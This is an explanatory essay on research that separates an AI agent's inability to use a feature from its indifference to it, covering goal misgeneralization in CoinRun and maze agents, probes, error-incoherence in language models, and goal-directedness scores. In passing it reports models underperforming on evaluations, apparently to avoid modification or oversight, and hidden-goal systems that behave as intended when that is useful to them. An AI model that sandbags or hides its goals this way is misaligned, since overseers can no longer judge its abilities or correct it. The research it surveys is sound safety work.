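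Sales fell by about 8 percent compared with similar products and with two other stores. A rise of 7.375 percent in the posted price would have cut sales by about 12 percent, so shoppers normally responded to the tax only about 35 percent as strongly as to an equal rise in the posted price. They evidently cared about the money, and most of them knew about the tax, since the median shopper in a survey correctly said whether a product was taxed for seven products out of eight.

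Chetty and colleagues couldn't rule out that 750 new tags had put some customers off for other reasons, so they also compared two taxes on beer across American states from 1970 to 2003. When an excise tax, which is part of the posted price, raised the total price by 1 percent, people drank about 0.9 percent less beer. The same increase through sales tax reduced consumption by only about 0.2 percent, and the difference was still there after three years.

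These results are evidence against indifference, but shoppers could have neglected the tax because calculating it takes effort or because they did not think of it at the shelf. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, call the first kind of cause a friction and the second a mental gap. Frictions include the effort of searching for information or paying attention to it, so an information price is a friction. Mental gaps also include mistaken beliefs about how the world works. A much higher tax should lead a shopper with a friction to calculate it, but may make no difference to someone who never thinks of the tax.

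Handel and Schwartzstein found that most of the highly cited studies in this area either assume one cause or lump several together. This does little harm if a policy steers people directly toward a better option, for instance by making it the default. But if a policy is meant to remove one obstacle, we can't predict its effect without knowing whether that obstacle is the cause.

### Why a finished network doesn't respond to higher stakes

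Shoppers can change their behavior when a price changes, but many trained neural networks can't. A network's policy π(a|s) depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these usually stay fixed after training, so the policy does too. If state 2 becomes more common, a network that always takes action 1 will keep taking it and be wrong more often. Like the X-ray network, it also won't respond to a change in the reward.

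This is true even of a network trained with an explicit penalty on information. The penalty that Malloy and colleagues use affects which policy the network learns, but once training ends, the network no longer compares the penalty with anything.

An experimenter who wants to vary the stakes or the frequency of each state has to train a new network for each setting. The exceptions are agents that adapt during use, such as one that keeps learning or a language model that can read about the new stakes in its instructions. If a second network learns to use a feature when more is at stake, we know that this training method and design can produce a network that uses it, but not whether the first network was able to use it.

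### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of a trained agent ignoring its intended goal comes from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

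Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Formally, they count an agent's behavior as goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward and is more probable under a policy that pursues some reward function than under one that pursues none. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the agent must remain robustly capable of pursuing the wrong goal.

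How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it seeks the coin, because the coin is often in its path. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 percent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

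The definition separates competent from incompetent behavior, but an agent that wants the coin could also run past it competently. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might fail to recognize the coin in an unfamiliar place. If it also expects coins to be at the right-hand end, running there is a sensible way to look for one. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so information about its position did not help the agent. This corresponds to state 2 never occurring in the two-state example, where even a tiny penalty for using information would lead an agent that wants the coin to ignore the coin's position.

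The agent may also have false beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. Its patients then start taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease can both fit everything the AI has seen and still imply that different treatments are better for these patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might expect one treatment to score up to 0.8 higher than the other or up to 0.4 lower, so an observer who knows its goal and all its past decisions still can't predict its choice. Predictions tend to be easier if the new situation was already common in the old environment.

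Beliefs about what is possible can have the same effect. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that wrongly thinks it can reach a target is more likely to pursue it, so a mistake about its capabilities can give it the wrong goal. Similarly, an agent might skip a coin because it thinks the ledge is too high.

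### Separating features that went together in training

An experimenter can find out which feature an agent responds to by separating features that always occurred together during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way.

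The agent was following color. We can't tell from this choice whether it couldn't recognize the shape or just cared more about the color. Offering it a yellow line and a yellow gem would help. If it usually chose the line, it must be able to tell the shapes apart. But if it chose each half the time, it might be unable to tell them apart or might not care.

Sometimes the agent's other behavior shows that it can perceive the neglected feature. In another maze, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It usually collected all the keys, including those it didn't need, before opening the remaining chests. It could recognize chests, because it opened them. It may have valued keys for their own sake, or it may have been unable to work out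 that it already had enough.

### How often must the features come apart?

Training new agents on levels with different coin positions is one way to change how common each state is. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at going for the coin when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

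*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the proportion more finely. A simulated mouse had to find cheese in a maze, and in most training levels the cheese was in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent or more of the training levels. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in about 1 percent of them.

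They also proved that standard training can produce such an agent if α is small. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and going to the corner is optimal whenever the cheese is there. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent scores within ε of the best possible score, it may produce this agent whenever α is no greater than ε.

An agent penalized for using information also ignores state 2 when that state's probability falls below a threshold. Stopping training slightly too early can produce such a threshold too, so finding one does not prove that the agent is penalized for using information.

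Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and use them more often. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels become more common in training. In the corner maze, all of these methods produced mice that went for the cheese when only 1 percent of the original levels were of this kind. The methods didn't always work, especially when the software had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts.

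These experiments show that the network's design doesn't prevent it from finding cheese in unusual places. The mice that failed could also navigate mazes, since they reached the corner whether or not the cheese was there. But a mouse that always went to the corner may never have learned to recognize cheese anywhere else.

### Looking for the coin inside the network

One way to find out what a particular network can perceive is to train a *probe*, a simple program trained to predict a feature, such as the coin's position, from the network's internal activity. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the position well on new levels, the network represents it in a form the probe can use.

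A successful probe makes it less likely that the agent ignores the coin because it can't see it. But the agent may still be unable to use the information if the parts of its network that choose actions have no access to it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which predicted rewards. The two learned different substitutes for the goal of reaching the coin, so a probe might find information that helps the critic but has no effect on the actor. An experimenter could check this by altering the activity that represents the coin's position and seeing whether the agent's actions change.

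A failed probe is also hard to interpret, since the information may be present in a more complicated form than the probe can detect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a related test on a CoinRun agent, training two helper programs to decide at each step whether the agent should act for itself or let an expert choose. One helper received the game's image, and the other received only the agent's internal features.

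The helper given the image called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given the agent's features called the expert 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It mostly called the expert near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't seem to represent the coin.

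This is suggestive, but weaker than a direct probe. Asking for help near ledges worked very well because coins were often on ledges, so the second helper had little reason to look for the coin. The agent's uncertainty is also ambiguous evidence. When Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure, it asked most often at the right-hand wall. They suggest it may have noticed that the coin was missing, which would mean it did represent the coin in its usual place. But training levels ended as soon as the agent reached the coin, so it may just have had no practice at standing by the wall.

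If the features don't represent the coin, the agent can't use the coin's position, but that inability may itself result from what the agent learned to pursue. Trinh and colleagues suspect that their training method leaves out whatever isn't immediately relevant to the reward. Running to the right was enough to earn every coin in training, so the network could earn the reward without representing the coin separately. The agent's inability to see the coin and its indifference to the coin may therefore both be effects of the same training.

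### A bigger coin or a little more training

An experimenter could make the coin larger or brighter, just as price tags made the tax easier to take into account. Trinh and colleagues note that the coin takes up very few pixels. If the agent started to go for larger coins, it would be hard to argue that it doesn't care about them, though it might be attracted to any large, bright object. To check for this, the experimenter should add other objects of the same size and color. If the agent still ignored the larger or brighter coin, it might not care about it, or it might not recognize a coin that looks different from those in training.

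Another approach is to briefly train the agent further on levels where the coin is in different places, and see how soon it begins to go for the coin. It should learn quickly if it already represents the coin's position and only has to connect that information to its actions, and more slowly if it first has to learn to recognize coins in new places. To judge its speed, the experimenter should give the same extra training to a new network and to one that learned to run right in levels without any coins. If the original agent learns much faster than both, it probably already had most of what it needed to go for the coin.

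Extra training also changes the agent, so if it pursues the coin afterward, that doesn't show that it wanted the coin before. If it learns quickly, that is evidence that it already had the ability, which makes it more likely that it ignored the coin for some other reason. Slow learning could mean that it lacked the ability, or that a strong habit of running right kept it from discovering that another path earns more reward.

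If the agent learned under an explicit information penalty, the experimenter can continue training with the same reward and a smaller penalty. The agent should then start to use a feature it ignored because of the penalty, but go on ignoring a feature that never affected the reward.

### Language-model agents

The same question arises with language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) separates several kinds of failure in these agents. In a failure of goal formation, the model turns its instructions into the wrong goal, such as a simpler substitute. In a failure of state construction, it misses, discards or fails to combine information it needs. In a third kind, the model starts with the right goal, but an obstacle leads it to pursue a different one. The researchers infer these causes from the agents' actions,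 so some cases will fit more than one. For example, an agent that never opens a relevant file may have overlooked it or may be pursuing a goal that doesn't require it.

Testing an agent's abilities separately can help. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) first measures how well a model does on subtasks, then predicts how well it would do on a larger task if it fully used those abilities. The larger tasks require gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Falling short of the predicted score is better evidence of a lack of effort than a low score alone, but some models may lack the skill of combining several abilities.

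The test also assumes that the models do their best on the subtasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites recent work in which models underperformed on evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If a model does this on the subtasks, a researcher will underestimate its abilities and mistake unwillingness for inability. This is one reason to examine a model's internal representations as well as its behavior.

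## Are the errors of language models noise or a consistent wrong aim?

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question thirty times, starting afresh each time, which is hard to do with a person, who remembers earlier answers. Hägele and colleagues used such repeated attempts to study how AI systems fail. They distinguish a model that consistently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend from a "hot mess", whose actions don't serve any goal. Their experiments measure how consistent a model's errors are, which is not quite the same as whether its actions serve a goal.

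### Splitting errors into bias and variance

For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Let f be the list of probabilities that the model gives in one attempt, and f̄ the average of f over many attempts. The Brier score, a standard squared error for forecasts, then splits into two parts:

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖².

The average error is the sum of the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and the variance, which measures how far single attempts are from the average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same errors and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between attempts. Because it is a share, a model can make fewer errors than another and still have higher error-incoherence. The main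 results use a similar split with logarithms instead of squares, and both versions gave similar patterns.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All write out their reasoning before answering, and all were current in mid-2025, when Hägele and colleagues did the research. Two of the tests were multiple-choice, one on difficult science questions (GPQA) and one on general knowledge (MMLU). A third, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks that involve repairing real software. A fourth had questions about AI safety, such as how the model feels about being shut down. Each model attempted every question or task at least 30 times.

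### Longer reasoning and larger models

When Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every model and kind of task. The questions with longer reasoning were harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than median reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The same was true of programming attempts that took more actions.

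This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model might reason for longer when it is already confused. When the experimenters instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of size was less clear. Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters were tested on 5,700 general-knowledge questions, and the larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions.

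Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which they take to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. But these networks always chose the most likely next digit, so their choices were not random. The variance came from using 4,096 different starting points, and it measures how much a network's final error depended on where it started.

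They also report an older survey in which five people ranked a total of 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the survey recorded only eleven people's opinions and did not measure behavior.

### How improvement can raise error-incoherence

In the programming tasks, the experimenters recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks) the model's code passed. Suppose the code passes a given test in a share p of attempts. The average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence on a single test, the variance divided by the error, is therefore p, the pass rate. The same holds under the Brier score for a multiple-choice question if the model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong one.

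When a model's pass rate on a hard test rises from 10 to 40 percent, its error-incoherence on that test therefore also rises from 10 to 40 percent. Once it always passes, the test adds nothing to either part of the error. On easy questions, a larger model may have stopped making most of its occasional mistakes, leaving mainly the questions it always gets wrong. On hard questions, it may sometimes succeed where a smaller model always fails. Ordinary improvement could thus produce the pattern in the Qwen3 results without any change in the models' aims.

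### Is bias a wrong goal, and is variance an accident?

Hägele and colleagues compare failures dominated by bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. Their blog post gives an example of such an accident, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

This comparison can mislead because bias and variance can each occur with or without a wrong goal. The parcel sorter that cares only about size and always uses the home bins makes the same mistake with every parcel for abroad, so its error-incoherence is 0 percent under the Brier score. If it tosses a coin for the destination, its error-incoherence is 50 percent, though its goal is the same. A sorter that wants to get both features right but can't read the destination also scores 0 percent if it always guesses "home" and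 50 percent if it tosses a coin.

Error-incoherence doesn't rise steadily with noise either. It is 87 percent for the noisy sorter with β = 2.55, 67 percent for a noisier one with β = 1.1, and 50 percent for one that chooses bins at random. As a sorter gets noisier, its average choice moves away from the right bin, and this counts as bias in the formula.

The form of the answer also affects how much error counts as bias. In the main multiple-choice results for Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models, Hägele and colleagues had the models give a probability for every option, instead of picking one, so that they could express uncertainty. But if a model has no idea of the answer and gives each of four options 25 percent on every attempt, it has no variance. All its error then counts as bias, even though its probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty.

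Some of the variance depends on the experimenter's choices. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and software then draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely ones, much as 1/β does in a Boltzmann policy. The Qwen3 models ran at a temperature of 0.6. At a temperature of 0, a model would give essentially the same answer to the same prompt every time, so nearly all of its error on that prompt would be bias, even though the network would be the same.

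The prompts also varied, since each multiple-choice question was usually presented with ten different sets of example questions, one set at a time, and the model answered three times with each set. If a model reliably follows the examples, its answers will look random to anyone who ignores the examples, just as the thermostat on a frost setting looks random to an observer who records only "cold" and "warm".

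A model may also have no preference. When the experimenters asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, its choice switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data. We can't tell from the answers whether the model was choosing noisily, unsure what to say or indifferent between the two.

### Criticism and replies

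An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the technical definition of "incoherence" differs from the word's usual meaning. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever errs. A broken program that always gives the same output is perfectly coherent. The critique also distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a lack of inclination. It applies this distinction to the small networks that imitated an optimizer, since nobody would say that the smallest of them had the wrong goal.

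The critique calls the claims about model size selective, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. The critique accepts the result about longer tasks but denies that any of the experiments support conclusions about much more capable AI.

One of the researchers replied that some of the writing did overstate the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The later version of the paper changes the conference abstract's term "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". The revised blog post says that intelligence and error-incoherence are inconsistently related, and calls the results a piece of evidence about future failures. It also says that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

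Another criticism is that the study leaves out models that deliberately hide their goals. A model that consistently pursued a hidden goal would show bias if the goal affected its answers. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with the wrong goal may behave as intended when that is useful to it. If such a system answered every test question correctly, its answers would have neither bias nor variance.

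### Where the errors lead

Bias and variance measure the size and consistency of errors, but an observer can also look at what the errors have in common. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* examined the errors of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in navigating to a goal square in a small maze. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, and 97.2 percent of its moves were the best available. Of the remaining moves, 75 percent went toward the key.

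This looks more like attraction to the key than random error. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even a random wrong move will often bring the model closer to the key. But in another maze, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It may value keys, or it may wrongly expect to need them, as video game players usually do.

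### Comparing performance with ability

To separate a lack of ability from a lack of interest, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* turns its comparison of actual and predicted performance into a score:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Here R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the predicted score if the model made full use of its abilities. A model that fully uses its abilities therefore gets 1 on this measure, even if its task score is low.

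In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. To find R*, the researchers first recorded the model's errors in estimating the height of single blocks. They then simulated 10,000 choices by an agent with those errors that always picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. If random towers average 15 cm and the simulated ones 17.5 cm, a model whose towers average 17 cm has a goal-directedness of 0.8.

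The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built its towers without measuring again. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

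The researchers checked whether the larger task's longer text explained the drop in performance and found that it didn't. The models may have been acting as if each measurement carried a penalty. They may also have had another goal, such as keeping their answers short, since developers often train models to do so. The researchers mention this possibility and note that their score covers only the goal stated in the prompt.

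Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compare the value of each action an agent takes with that of the best action. Their measure therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that can't find the best action from one that doesn't want to.

### A score for a candidate goal

MacDermott and colleagues had earlier proposed maximum entropy goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). An observer picks a candidate reward function (the paper calls it a utility function) and measures how much better a Boltzmann policy for it predicts the agent's actions than a uniform guess does. The algorithms for computing this score come from a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the score, because the observer fits the policy's β to the data. The score is zero if the reward depends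 only on things the agent can't influence, such as which parcel arrives next, because all actions are then equally good and the Boltzmann policy is uniform too.

A reward for "whatever the agent does" would fit any policy, which is the difficulty behind Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids this by letting the observer define goals over states of the world rather than the agent's actions. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method only in small simulated environments.

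The table shows the three measures for parcel sorters, calculated with the intended reward, which a sorter earns by getting both features right. For goal-directedness, we first test each sorter separately on naming the size and naming the destination, then multiply the two success rates to predict its score on the full task.

| Sorter | Correct bin | Error-incoherence | Goal-directedness given ability | Maximum entropy score |
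|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, β = 2.55 | 81% | 87% | 0.92 | 1.00 bit |
| Ceiling of 1 bit | 81% | 87% | 0.75 | 1.00 bit |
| Wants both right, can't read the destination, tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.21 bits |
| Cares only about size, tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.21 bits |

Only the measure that allows for ability separates the last two sorters, and only if the sorter that cares about size tries its best when we test whether it can read destinations. If it tosses a coin in that test too, we will conclude that it can't read them and give it a score of 1.

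The sorter with the 1-bit ceiling has the opposite problem. It can name either a parcel's size or its destination perfectly when that is its only task, because each takes only 1 bit. We then expect it to sort every parcel correctly and, when it fails, mistake its limited capacity for a lack of effort.

The maximum entropy score can separate a simple goal from noise if the observer thinks of the right candidate goal. When the candidate goal is the right size, the last two sorters score 1 bit and the noisy one scores about 0.45. But the sorter that can't read the destination still looks indifferent to it.

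### Inferring a language model's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning would in principle give a fuller description of a language model's goals. But *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* notes that language-model agents are unlikely to meet the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's experiments, so it looks for goal-related information inside the network instead.

Knowing how a model was trained would remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose a developer trains a language model to earn reward but penalizes it for departing from an earlier version. If training finds the best policy, Ortega and Braun's formula applies, with the earlier version's policy p₀(a|s) as the default:

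π(a|s) ∝ p₀(a|s) exp(βR(s,a)).

An observer who has both versions can then recover the reward as she would for an agent penalized for using information, replacing p(a) with p₀(a|s). If she has only the finished model, she can't tell which of its tendencies were inherited and which reflect the reward.

Even with both versions, the reward she recovers explains only what training changed on the prompts she has examined. If training stopped early, using the formula would lead her to attribute the resulting errors to the reward. The model may also respond to something that was only correlated with reward in training, as the CoinRun agent did.

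### What behavior can predict in new settings

As the medical AI example showed, knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices in a new setting. To work out when it is enough, Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent picks the action it believes is best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. They call the agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

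The new drug gives all of the medical AI's patients the same blood pressure, which 40 percent of them already had before taking it. Treatment A worked for all of that 40 percent, and treatment B worked for half of them. The AI has no evidence of how the other 60 percent would respond at the new level, so it may expect either treatment to work for none of them, all of them or any share in between. Across all patients, it could expect treatment A to work for between 40 and 100 percent, and treatment B for between 20 and 80 percent. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

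If 80 percent of patients had already had that blood pressure, the ranges would be 80 to 100 percent and 40 to 60 percent, and the observer would know that the AI will choose treatment A. Bellot and colleagues prove that this comparison is exact, meaning that if the worst case for one action doesn't beat the best case for another, some set of beliefs that fits all the data makes the second action at least as good.

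So a model that answers every test question correctly and consistently may still be unpredictable in a situation that was rare in the tests. Ruling out a single action can be enough for safety if that action is the dangerous one. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't infer from behavior alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.
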